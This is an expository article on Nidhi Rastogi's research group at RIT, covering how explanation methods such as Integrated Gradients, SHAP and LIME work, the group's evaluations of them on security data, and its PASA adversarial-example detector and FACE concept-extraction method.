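# Nidhi Rastogi's research on explainable and trustworthy machine learning for security

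## Why security models need explaining, and how explanation methods work

Nidhi Rastogi is an assistant professor of software engineering at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), where she leads the AI4Sec Research Lab. According to her biography, *About Nidhi Rastogi*, she joined RIT in August 2021, after a doctorate and a research post at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. She studies explainability, meaning whether people can understand, and so sensibly rely on, the machine-learning models that flag malware, intrusions and other attacks. She also works on threat intelligence, the gathering and organising of knowledge about attacks and attackers. Her group has built knowledge graphs of malware, which are databases that record how programs, weaknesses and attackers are related. It also produced *CTIBench* (2024), by Md Tanvirul Alam, Dipkamal Bhusal and colleagues, a set of threat-intelligence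 tests for large language models. Students lead many of the papers. Rastogi's CV lists Bhusal as the doctoral researcher on explainable AI and Alam as the one on threat intelligence.

In the abstract of a February 2022 talk, *Contextual Security* (2022), Rastogi says the field's goal should be a "contextual, and trustworthy explanation of cyberattacks" and announces work on both knowledge graphs and explanations. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Enigma2022* (2022) reports that she used the talk to urge researchers to look past accuracy and precision scores and to help analysts "by inference with confidence and context". Her CV lists a Toyota InfoTech grant titled "Unstable Explanations: A Challenge for Model Interpretation" and an IBM grant on trust and deep learning in cybersecurity. In 2025, she said of language models that "there should always be a human in the loop", in remarks carried by OODA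 Loop's *Researchers develop cybersecurity test for AI being used by Google*.

### Why accuracy is not enough

People who use security models usually work in a security operations center (SOC), the team that reviews security alerts and responds to attacks. Detectors scan network traffic, system logs or files and flag possible attacks, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate. Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues observed in *Survey Perspective* (2025) that analysts struggle with the volume of alerts, false alarms and missing context.

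A model's accuracy is the share of test cases it classifies correctly. When attacks are rare, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular alert is real. If 100 of a million connections are attacks, a detector that correctly classifies 99% of the attacks and 99% of the harmless connections raises 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in a hundred is real. (A detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate on the same traffic.) An analyst needs another way to tell the 99 real alerts from the false ones.

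Knowing what a detector based its verdict on can help an analyst decide whether to trust it. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a port scan, in which an attacker tries many of a machine's numbered entry points to see which ones respond. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security. Rastogi is a co-author, and the ARES conference published the paper in 2023.) The detector receives features such as addresses, protocol types and packet lengths. Its verdict deserves trust if it rests on a high number of short connections with few successful logins, which an analyst would recognize as typical of a scan. If it rested instead on a source address that happened to recur in the training data, the alert might still be correct, but the analyst would have good reason to doubt the next one.

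Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in another *SoK*, warn that a model can learn accidental associations in its training data, do well in tests because of them, and fail on new data. They add that explanations also matter legally, because courts do not admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it bears on the case.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

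The direct remedy is to use a model that people can read. An analyst can follow every test in a small decision tree from the input to the verdict, and can see the weight of each feature in a linear model. Such models are interpretable by construction, as long as people can understand their input features. Nadeem and colleagues mention studies that made such models unreadable by replacing the feature names with integers.

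A neural network is a black-box model, meaning that people cannot readily follow how it turns input into output. Security teams use black-box models anyway because they often perform better, especially on raw data such as system logs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called this a tension between accuracy and interpretability. The amount of accuracy an interpretable system must give up is debatable and probably depends on the data. *ExAI5G* (2026), on intrusion detection in 5G mobile networks, reports 99.9% accuracy with a compact set of logical rules and argues that a slight gain in performance may not justify an unexplainable detector.

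If a black-box model is kept, its decisions can only be explained post hoc, by a separate method that runs afterwards. This adds a new source of error, because the explanation may be plausible but wrong about the model. Researchers therefore ask about an explanation's faithfulness (called fidelity in some papers), which is how well it reflects what the model used to make its decision.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a single alert, while a global explanation covers the model's behavior over many inputs, which suits a developer looking for bias or reliance on irrelevant features. Analysts mostly need local explanations. These can be rules or comparisons with a similar input that would have received the opposite verdict, but the most popular form is feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its influence on the output.

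### How the methods assign scores

A detector takes an input with features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and produces an output f(x), such as a score for "attack". Gradient-based explanation methods compute each feature's attribution from the model's internal derivatives or activations. Perturbation-based methods change the input and measure how the output changes, so they don't need access to the model's internals.

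The Gradient method computes the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input, which is the rate at which the output would change if feature i changed slightly. It needs only one backward pass through the network. Its weakness is saturation. If a feature has already raised the output to its maximum, changing that feature slightly has no effect, so its derivative is zero even though it contributed to the output. GradientXInput multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, so it has the same problem.

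Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by measuring the slope along a whole route. In their method, Integrated Gradients, the user first picks a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image. The method then travels in a straight line from x′ to x and accumulates the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

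Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they account for the entire change in the output, a property the paper calls completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that a short list of axioms singles out their method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to that claim, and they supply four new sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of methods. These results don't determine which baseline to use, and a "neutral" network record is harder to picture than a black image.

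*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which also uses a baseline, called a reference. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation on the actual input with its activation on the reference input, and passes the differences back to the features in one backward pass.

Occlusion is the plainest perturbation-based method. It replaces one feature with a baseline value, runs the model again and records the difference:

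Occlusionᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

It then restores the feature and moves on to the next.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single decision with a small, readable model. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the black box on each, and fits a linear regression to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The regression's coefficients are the scores. Bhusal and colleagues point out that LIME treats features as independent, which in security data they often are not.

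SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory. The features are players who join a coalition one at a time, and the output is the payoff they produce together. A feature's score, its Shapley value, is the average change in payoff when it joins, over every possible order of joining:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only attribution of this additive form with all three of these properties: the scores and a base value add up to the output; an absent feature scores zero; and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set S.

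The proof takes v as given, but a neural network cannot simply run with a feature missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem leaves the choice of v open and that the choice has consequences. One can set absent features to a baseline or average the output over other data. Lundberg and Lee originally defined v as the expected output given the features that are present, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recounts. Exact computation is also difficult because the number of orderings grows as n!, so practical versions estimate the values. KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, but it weights each copy by its coalition's role in the Shapley formula rather than by its closeness to the original.

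DeepAID is an explanation method designed for security. When a detector flags an input as anomalous, DeepAID searches, under constraints suited to security data, for a nearby input that the detector accepts as normal. The explanation is the difference between the two inputs, not a set of scores. For the port scan, the normal input might be a record with fewer connections and more successful logins, so the analyst would see what had to change for the alarm to stop.

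### One alarm, several explanations

These methods can disagree even on a very small detector. Let x₁ and x₂ be two warning signs, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the detector compute f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), so that either sign alone raises the alarm. Suppose both signs are present, which makes the input (1, 1) and the output 1, and let the baseline be (0, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues used a network of this form to show how saturation can produce misleading explanations.

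At (1, 1) the sum is 2, past the point where the output stops rising, so Gradient gives each sign a score of 0. Occlusion removes one sign at a time. Without the first sign, the output is still min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, and the same is true without the second, so Occlusion also gives both signs 0.

Integrated Gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), on which f = min(2α, 1). The slope with respect to each sign is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each sign receives 0.5. SHAP, with absent signs set to the baseline, averages over the two orders in which the signs can be added. The first sign added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each sign again receives 0.5 on average.

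LIME's scores depend on how it weights the combinations of signs. If it tries all four and weights them equally, the regression also yields 0.5 for each sign. The less weight it gives the distant case (0, 0), the only one without an alarm, the closer both scores get to 0. SHAP's scores likewise depend on the choice of v. If v averages absent signs over traffic in which each is independently present half the time, the expected output is 0.75 before either sign is added, and each sign scores only 0.125. A search like DeepAID's would select (0, 0) and identify both signs, since every other combination raises an alarm.

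All four calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Gradient measures the effect of a slight change to the present input, and Occlusion measures the effect of removing one sign while the other stays. Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide the whole difference between the baseline and the alarm between the two signs. An analyst who does not know which of these a tool computes can misread any of them. Scores of zero for both signs suggest that neither mattered, though together they are the entire reason for the alarm. If each sign scores one half, the analyst may think that clearing one would halve the alarm, when it would leave the alarm unchanged.

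Integrated Gradients and SHAP can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, which sets the result because it is the smaller value, while the Shapley calculation splits the output equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They also could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method, which makes it hard to tell whether an odd-looking explanation is the detector's fault.

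### What was known by 2022

Security researchers had begun to adapt these tools some years earlier. LEMNA, published in 2018, modified LIME for security data. It replaced the single linear regression with a mixture of several and, to capture dependence between features, added a fused lasso, a penalty that pushes neighboring features toward similar weights. In 2020 Warnecke and colleagues quantitatively compared explanation methods for deep learning in security. Bhusal and colleagues cite that comparison as evidence that the general-purpose methods LIME and SHAP are unreliable, and that LEMNA, which was meant to improve on them, may do even worse.

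Nadeem and colleagues counted 42 articles on explainability, learning and cybersecurity in 2015 and more than 2,600 in 2021. They reviewed over 300 papers and classified 75. Of these, 58% aimed to help model users, such as analysts, make decisions, but researchers had run user studies in only 14% of the cases. Nadeem and colleagues concluded that many tools came from designers with little idea of how analysts would fit them into their work.

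Bhusal and colleagues saw a gap in both earlier studies. Warnecke and colleagues had measured explanations without a qualitative analysis, and Nadeem and colleagues had surveyed the field without evaluating the methods, apart from one worked case with LIME and SHAP. Rastogi's group set out to combine measurements of several methods with interviews in which security experts judged the results. The group describes its usability analysis as, to the best of its knowledge, the first of its kind in security. That claim should be read narrowly, because some researchers had already put explanations in front of users, as the 14% in Nadeem's survey shows.

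## Testing explanation methods on logs, malware and images, 2022–2023

Bhusal and colleagues published two versions of their study, in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 version covers nine explanation methods: Gradient, GradientXInput, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, SHAP, Occlusion, DeepAID and GradientShap. The group tried explanations on three tasks (finding anomalies in system logs, detecting malicious PDF files and spotting manipulated images) and interviewed four security experts about the results. It concluded that the methods often contradict one another and that their usability is very poor.

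### Eight measures and four expert criteria

The 2022 version defines eight numerical measures. To measure faithfulness, the tester removes each feature in turn and records how far the model's confidence in its verdict falls. In a faithful explanation, removing the highest-scoring features causes the largest falls. Bhusal and colleagues use "fidelity" only for methods such as LIME that fit a simple substitute model, and measure it by how closely the substitute's outputs match those of the black-box model.

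Stability has two parts. One is the overlap between the top features when the same method explains the same input twice. The other is the number of edits needed to turn the ranked feature list for one input into the list for a nearly identical input. Sparsity is the share of features the explanation leaves out, which matters because an analyst can't check thousands of them. Contrastivity is how much the explanations of a malicious and a harmless input differ. The last three are robustness to noise and deliberate attack, efficiency (running time), and privacy, meaning how little an attacker can learn about the training data from the explanations.

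The group used four criteria for expert review: how much expertise a reader needs, what type of explanation the method gives, whether the explanation is consistent with what experts know, and whether an analyst could act on it. Bhusal and colleagues saw no use in having laypeople judge explanations, since security logs mean little to them. They think the best test is to build explanations into analysts' daily work and see whether decisions improve, which their own interviews did not do.

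### One sequence of log events

DeepLog is a neural network that reads a log as a sequence of events and predicts the next one. It learns only from normal logs, so an event it fails to predict counts as an anomaly. The group trained it on logs from the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores large files across many machines. The data contain 11.2 million entries of 29 kinds, and Hadoop experts had labeled 2.9% of the entries anomalous. DeepLog read ten events at a time. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were real) was 95.28%, and its recall (the share of anomalies it caught) was 93.37%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 94.32%.

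The worked example is the sequence 4, 10, 9, 13, 6, 7, 10, 13, 6, 10, followed by event 9. Event 4 means a machine is receiving a block of data, and event 10 means the process handling a block is terminating. Events 9, 13 and 6 are errors, and event 7 is an interruption. DeepLog correctly flagged the sequence, but some explanation methods gave event 4 a positive weight, as evidence for an anomaly, and others gave it a negative one. An expert with ten years' experience of network log anomalies was surprised that event 4 ranked so high and said event 10 should come first. The expert also wanted to know the level of confidence in each ranking.

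In the 2022 version, the group compared LIME with DeepAID on the same sequence. LIME put most weight on events 10 and 7. DeepAID left all ten events unchanged and replaced only the one that followed, an error, with event 1, "Verification succeeded". LIME scored the ten events that DeepLog reads, while DeepAID could also change the event that DeepLog failed to predict, so the two answers are less contradictory than they look. An analyst would have one log line to check with DeepAID's answer and several with LIME's.

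One sequence is enough to show that the explanation methods can disagree, but not to estimate how often they do. Neither the disagreement nor the expert's ranking shows which method is wrong. The ranking describes what makes a log suspicious to a person, and DeepLog may have used something else.

### The PDF detector and the missing JavaScript

For the malware test, the group trained a small neural network on the Mimicus data, which Warnecke, Arp and colleagues had also used in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019). The data contain 5,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious PDF files, each described by 135 features, such as the number of fonts, the number of JavaScript elements and the positions of images.

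The group then compared the ten features that each method ranked highest. The top ten were identical for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients shared six with SHAP but only one each with LIME and Occlusion. A second expert, with ten years' experience building malware defenses, would accept only a method that ranked pos_image_avg (the average position of images in the file) first, followed by the maximum and minimum positions. The lists from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT begin in that order. The expert also asked for the reasons a feature ranked highly, which none of the scores provide.

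The Integrated Gradients list contains no count of JavaScript elements, although Bhusal and colleagues call those counts key signs of PDF malware. Warnecke and colleagues found JavaScript in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. When they applied Integrated Gradients to their own network trained on the same data, two JavaScript counts were among the top features for malicious files.

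*Poster*, a 2024 conference poster by Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, shows the likely cause. It lists the top-ranked features for six methods and reports an F1 score of 98.66% for the network. Plain Gradient ranks one JavaScript count second and another fourth. GradientXInput has neither in its top ten, and shares eight of its ten features with Integrated Gradients. GradientXInput differs from Gradient only in multiplying by the feature's value, so the network was sensitive to the JavaScript counts, and the multiplication pushed them off the list.

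For example, suppose a linear detector's output is 2 × (number of JavaScript elements) + 0.01 × (image position), and a file has one JavaScript element and an image at position 500. Gradient scores the features 2 and 0.01, so JavaScript ranks first. GradientXInput, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, score them 2 and 5, so image position ranks first. The rankings would also differ for a file with no JavaScript, because the last two methods would give the JavaScript count a score of zero. Warnecke and colleagues had converted every feature to 0 or 1, so no feature could rank higher just because its value was larger.

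In the 2022 version, LIME and LEMNA both ranked two JavaScript counts and a count of actions as the most important features of a malicious file. Removing these three features sharply lowered the classifier's confidence, so this network relied on JavaScript. With SHAP's ranking, the group had to remove 40 features before the prediction changed. The 2023 network may have differed, but an analyst who saw only the Integrated Gradients list would have no hint of JavaScript, the most familiar warning sign in the file.

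### Adversarial images

In the third test, the group used explanations to try to detect adversarial examples, which here were images altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The group measured how widely the attribution scores spread for normal and altered images, set a threshold on the spread, and calculated the precision and recall of the resulting detector. The spread differed between the two kinds of image when the explanations came from Gradient, but Integrated Gradients, the most faithful method in the PDF test, showed no statistically significant difference.

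The thresholds, precision and recall do not transfer to other datasets or methods. An image with more pixels divides its attribution among more scores, which changes their spread even without an attack. The methods also score features on different scales, so a defender would need a new threshold for every combination of data, model and method. The group's later detector, PASA, measures how attributions change when noise is added, and Integrated Gradients proved useful for that after all.

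### What the scores reward

Bhusal and colleagues also scored the methods numerically on the PDF data. The table shows their faithfulness results beside those of Warnecke and colleagues, who removed the top-ranked features one by one and measured the area under the curve of the model's remaining confidence. Confidence falls quickly when the explanation is good, so lower numbers are better in the Warnecke column.

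| Method | Faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues (higher is better) | Area under curve, Warnecke and colleagues (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.777 | 0.206 |
| Occlusion | 0.676 | not tested |
| GradientXInput | 0.668 | not tested |
| LIME | 0.217 | 0.257 |
| SHAP | 0.171 | 0.565 |
| Gradient | 0.105 | 0.213 |

In both studies, Integrated Gradients came out ahead and SHAP was far behind. Warnecke and colleagues also found Integrated Gradients the most accurate of six methods and SHAP the least accurate across all four of their security systems. But Gradient nearly tied for first in one of the two studies and came last in the other. The 0-or-1 features probably explain much of this difference, since multiplying a derivative by 1 leaves it unchanged.

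Bhusal and colleagues conclude that methods that pass information back through the network, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, beat perturbation-based ones such as LIME and SHAP. Their results support this for the methods they name, but not for the two groups as a whole. Gradient, which belongs to the first group, comes last in the table, and GradientXInput, from the same group, does worse than Occlusion, which is perturbation-based.

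Occlusion's high score should be discounted somewhat, because the faithfulness test is almost the same calculation that produces Occlusion's scores. The way a tester removes features can also favor particular methods. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. If wᵢ is a feature's weight and xᵢ its value, setting the feature to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. GradientXInput, Occlusion and Integrated Gradits all produce that number, so they rank the features perfectly. If the tester adds random noise to the feature instead, the expected change is proportional to wᵢ alone, and Gradient ranks the features perfectly. Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier and found that the methods' ranking again depended heavily on the replacement value.

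In the PDF results, those three methods rank highest and Gradient ranks lowest, which is the pattern that replacement with zeros would favor. The PDF network is not linear, so the match is only suggestive, but the gap between 0.777 and 0.105 may be due as much to the test as to the explanations. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, the software that the group used for its scores, warn that the choice of perturbation usually affects results significantly, as does the treatment of positive and negative scores.

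Integrated Gradients also did poorly on relative output stability, which compares the change in an explanation with the change in the model's output when the input changes slightly. But it had the best result of the four methods on the poster for max-sensitivity, which measures the largest change in the explanation alone (0.183, against 0.726 for Gradient). Both results are possible because a very confident classifier's output may hardly change, which makes even a small change in the explanation large by comparison.

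Another column in the 2023 results, the parameter randomization test, calls for caution. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to find explanations that don't depend on the model. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and explains the same input again. If the new explanation resembles the old one, the method cannot be describing what the network learned. A low correlation is therefore good, as DEEL's documentation for another testing toolkit, *Model Randomization Metric*, states. Bhusal and colleagues define the measure as a correlation but mark higher values as better, which would favor the methods that depend least on the model.

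### Is the model or the explanation at fault?

Occlusion had a faithfulness score of 0.676, but its explanations were judged poor. Bhusal and colleagues argue that this is why an evaluation needs both metrics and expert review. A method can score well while giving high importance to features unrelated to the attack, and only someone who knows the attack will notice. But experts can't tell by looking at an explanation whether it is stable or reflects the model. For example, after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several layers of an image network, the Integrated Gradients picture of a bird still looked like the bird, although the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original explanation.

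The argument for judging explanations by both faithfulness and coherence with expert knowledge is sound, but it doesn't cover cases where the two conflict. If a detector relies on irrelevant features, a faithful explanation will list them, and an expert will call the explanation bad when the detector is what needs fixing. This could happen with the PDF data, where Warnecke and colleagues found that their network used the number of trailer sections and US-letter-sized boxes in a file, which they regarded as accidents of the dataset. Coherence with expert knowledge is a reasonable test of a detector and its explanation together, but when used to test the explanation method alone, it can penalize a method for accurately showing what the detector uses.

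In their 2024 poster, Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that most methods gave weight to features that don't indicate malice, such as the number of keywords, and that it is unclear whether the model or the explanation method is responsible. One way to find out would be to build a detector that relies on features known in advance and see which explanation methods identify them.

Retraining a network can also change its explanations. Warnecke and colleagues trained several substitute networks to imitate their PDF detector, then explained them all with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. On average, only about 55% of the top ten features matched those of the original detector. Two networks that behave alike can have different explanations, both of which may be right.

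Four interviews are too few to rank nine methods, but they are better evidence of what experts ask for. The log and malware experts said that a list of scores was not enough, and that they wanted to know how certain the ranking was or why it included a feature.

### Explanations that attackers can read too

Bhusal and colleagues argue that errors in explanations matter more in security than in image recognition. A heat map that highlights a few irrelevant pixels still gives a fair idea of which parts of an image a classifier used, but one wrongly scored byte or log event can lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Speed also matters. Warnecke and colleagues needed about an hour to produce one LEMNA explanation for the largest Android app in their tests.

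Attackers can also exploit explanations, either by manipulating an input so that its explanation looks innocent or by using explanations to learn about the model and its training data. Nadeem and colleagues complain that security researchers sometimes design explanations for analysts without considering that adversaries may see them too. Bhusal and colleagues cite evidence that explanations computed by passing information back through the network, which include those from the methods they found most faithful, leak more about the training data than perturbation-based ones do. It is unclear how serious the manipulation threat is in practice. Warnecke and colleagues note that the known attacks on explanations mostly suit images, where a change can be imperceptibly small, and that the same changes would often break a working program.

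The 2022 version proposes a pipeline to address these worries. A team would first train its detector with a method that protects the data, such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. Another option is federated learning, where several organizations train on their own data and share only the resulting models. When the detector raised an alarm, a post-hoc method would show the analyst which features drove it. A knowledge graph would then add context: where and when the events happened, what else was going on, how the events were related, and what weaknesses the affected systems had. In the log example, the analyst would see that event 10 ranked first and could also look up what that machine had been doing at the time. This comes closer to the reasons the malware expert wanted than any attribution score does.

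The group did not test the pipeline as a whole. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy, privacy and interpretability trade off, so private training could make the detector somewhat less accurate. For data with few features, the poster recommends simply using an interpretable model such as Lasso regression, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero. The PDF detector, with 135 features, looks like a candidate, but the poster doesn't report how accurate a Lasso version would be.

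## Attempts to make detectors and explanations more reliable, 2024–2025

After the 2023 study found explanations unstable, Rastogi co-authored four papers on explanation methods and malware detectors. Bhusal led the two on explanation methods. PASA uses the instability to detect attacks, and FACE ties explanations of image models more closely to the models' predictions. Alam led the other two, on how well malware detectors perform over time and whether their published scores can be trusted.

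### PASA: instability as a warning sign

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, proposed a way to catch adversarial examples before anyone acts on the model's verdict. The name stands for Prediction & Attribution Sensitivity Analysis. PASA takes an input x, adds a little random noise to make a second version x′, and runs the model on both. It then computes two measures:

Prediction sensitivity: δ₁ = ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₁

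Attribution sensitivity: δ₂ = ‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖₁

Z(x) is the list of raw class scores the network computes before converting them to probabilities, and IG(x) is the list of Integrated Gradients attributions. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. If the noise changes a two-class network's scores from (4, 1) to (3.5, 1.2), δ₁ is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

To set the thresholds, the group measured both changes on 5,000 benign inputs and chose cut-offs that would wrongly flag 1%, 5% or 10% of a separate benign set. PASA rejects an input if either measure falls on the wrong side of its threshold. (The paper's account of its experiments gives a laxer rule, under which one acceptable measure is enough for an input to pass.)

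Whether high or low sensitivity to noise suggests an adversarial image depends on the data. Noise changes the scores of adversarial images more than those of benign ones on MNIST, a set of small grayscale digits, but less on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that ordinary photographs lie close to the boundaries between classes, where noise easily shifts the scores, while the adversarial versions lie far from anything in the training data, where noise has little effect.

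For an analyst, an attribution that shifts when the input barely changes is a defect. PASA uses these shifts to detect adversarial inputs, because adding noise changes their attributions by a different amount from those of ordinary inputs. The attributions don't have to explain the model correctly for this to work.

The paper's derivation shows that attributions in a single-layer network change roughly in proportion to the output, which would make the second measure, attribution sensitivity (δ₂), nearly redundant. In deep networks, however, it does add information. Against one common attack on a CIFAR-10 network, prediction sensitivity alone did worse than chance, while attribution sensitivity alone did at least as well as the two together. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, neither measure was good enough alone against the same attack, but the combination was excellent.

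### What PASA caught and what it missed

The group tested PASA on four image datasets and an updated version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used network-intrusion dataset. They used five standard attacks, most of them at several strengths on the images, and compared PASA with four other detectors that also set their thresholds from benign data. Feature Squeezing filters the image and checks whether the prediction changes. MagNet reconstructs the input with a network trained on clean data and measures the error. TWS adds noise and uses only the predicted probabilities. U-LOO flags inputs whose attributions are unusually spread out, much as in the group's 2023 image test.

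The table gives the average area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The intrusion row averages the paper's results for the five attacks.

| Data and network | PASA | MagNet | U-LOO | Feature Squeezing | TWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
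| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Network intrusion | 0.98 | not applicable | 0.70 | not applicable | not applicable |

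PASA came first everywhere except on MNIST, where the images are so small that Integrated Gradients has little detail to work with. The 14% lead on CIFAR-10 that the paper highlights matches the ResNet result. On the other CIFAR-10 network, PASA and MagNet performed almost equally. PASA's large lead on ImageNet is partly due to the group's reuse of the MagNet version built for CIFAR-10, since MagNet's designers had not evaluated it on ImageNet.

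An average AUC also doesn't show how well PASA performs when false alarms have to be rare. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, it caught 82.2% of the adversarial images from one attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, but only 6.8% from the same attack on the VGG network. Even a 1% rate would flood a SOC with false alarms, since nearly all the traffic it screens is harmless.

The intrusion result matters most for security and is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. Only U-LOO was available for comparison, because the other three methods were designed for images or did not work with two classes. The attacks changed the numerical features directly, and Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic might never produce such features. The paper also gives two accuracies for the intrusion model, 99.04% in the text and 80.18% in an appendix.

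PASA requires little computation. It took about 0.016 seconds per input, compared with 0.054 for U-LOO and under 0.009 for each of the other three methods. Setup took 15 seconds, compared with 21 minutes for MagNet, which trains its own network. PASA's thresholds come from benign data alone, as the paper's term "unsupervised" implies, but the noise level has to suit the dataset, and the group chose it by trying several values on a set that included adversarial examples.

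### An attacker who knows about PASA

The group also tested PASA against an attacker who knows how PASA works, since a detector can look strong only because nobody has tried to evade it. The attacker tries to make an adversarial image resemble the original in its attributions, its raw scores or both. In these tests, which used the CIFAR-10 ResNet, every attack still fooled the classifier.

| What the attacker imitates | PASA's AUC | Seconds per image |
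|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary attack) | 0.98 | 0.065 |
| Attributions | 0.75 | 26.21 |
| Raw scores | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.69 | 28.33 |

Bhusal and colleagues stress that the combined attack takes over 400 times as long as an ordinary one, and that PASA's 0.69 was still the best result among the five detectors on those images. But an attacker who imitates only the raw scores gets most of the benefit in a third of a second. Attributions were harder to imitate, with those of the altered images overlapping the originals by only 43% on average. This suggests that Integrated Gradients is the more robust half of the defense, although the detector's performance fell about as much whether the attacker targeted attributions or raw scores.

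PASA also has trouble detecting attacks that keep the total change to an image very small. Against one of these, its AUC was 0.59, little better than guessing, and the other four detectors did worse. The group does not expect PASA to work directly on attacks that paste a patch onto part of an image.

### FACE: concepts that preserve the prediction

A person can't learn much from attribution scores for single pixels. A concept-based explanation identifies larger features that the model relies on, such as fur or ears. In *FACE* (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction), presented at the NeurIPS conference, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) tried to find such concepts automatically while keeping them faithful to what the model does.

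FACE splits an image classifier into an encoder, which turns each image into a list of internal activations, and a head, which turns the activations into a prediction. It collects the activations for many images of one class into a table and approximates that table as the product of two smaller ones, U and W. Each column of W is a concept, a pattern of activations that tends to recur, and U records how strongly each concept appears in each image. No entry in U or W can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. The group used 25 concepts. A separate calculation ranks the concepts by how much of the variation in the output each one accounts for, and the user sees the image patches where the top concepts are strongest.

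Two earlier methods, ICE and CRAFT, do much the same, but they only try to make the product close to A. That isn't enough. Suppose an image's activations are (10, 1) and the head pays attention only to the second number. The approximation (10, 0) has a squared error of 1 and can change the prediction, while (8, 1) has a squared error of 4 and leaves the prediction alone. A method that minimizes error prefers the first. FACE adds a penalty for changing the prediction:

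minimize ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

Here h is the head and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The group started with images that the model classified correctly and replaced their activations with each method's approximation. The model still recognized only 40% of the trains with CRAFT's approximation, but 100% of the images in every class with FACE's. For a class of people with gray hair, the methods also produced different top concepts, which were hair for CRAFT, the forehead for ICE, and facial features for FACE. If FACE is right, the model relied mainly on facial features, not on hair as a person would assume.

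The group tested faithfulness by deleting the most important concepts in turn and measuring how far accuracy fell. On ImageNet with a ResNet, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484 (higher is better). FACE also led when the group started from a blank representation and added the concepts back, scoring 0.969 against 0.932 for CRAFT and 0.908 for ICE. It led on both tests across all three datasets and both networks. Its smallest lead on the deletion test was on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, where it scored 0.635 and CRAFT scored 0.604.

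These tests somewhat favor FACE because they check whether concepts reproduce the model's predictions, which FACE trains its concepts to do. The paper also proves that the total difference between the two sets of probabilities can't exceed √(2 × KL), but this bound is loose. At the average divergence on ImageNet with the ResNet, 0.220, it allows a difference of 0.66 out of a possible 2. The penalty applies to all 25 concepts together, so it keeps their combined effect close to the original but doesn't guarantee that the model uses any particular concept.

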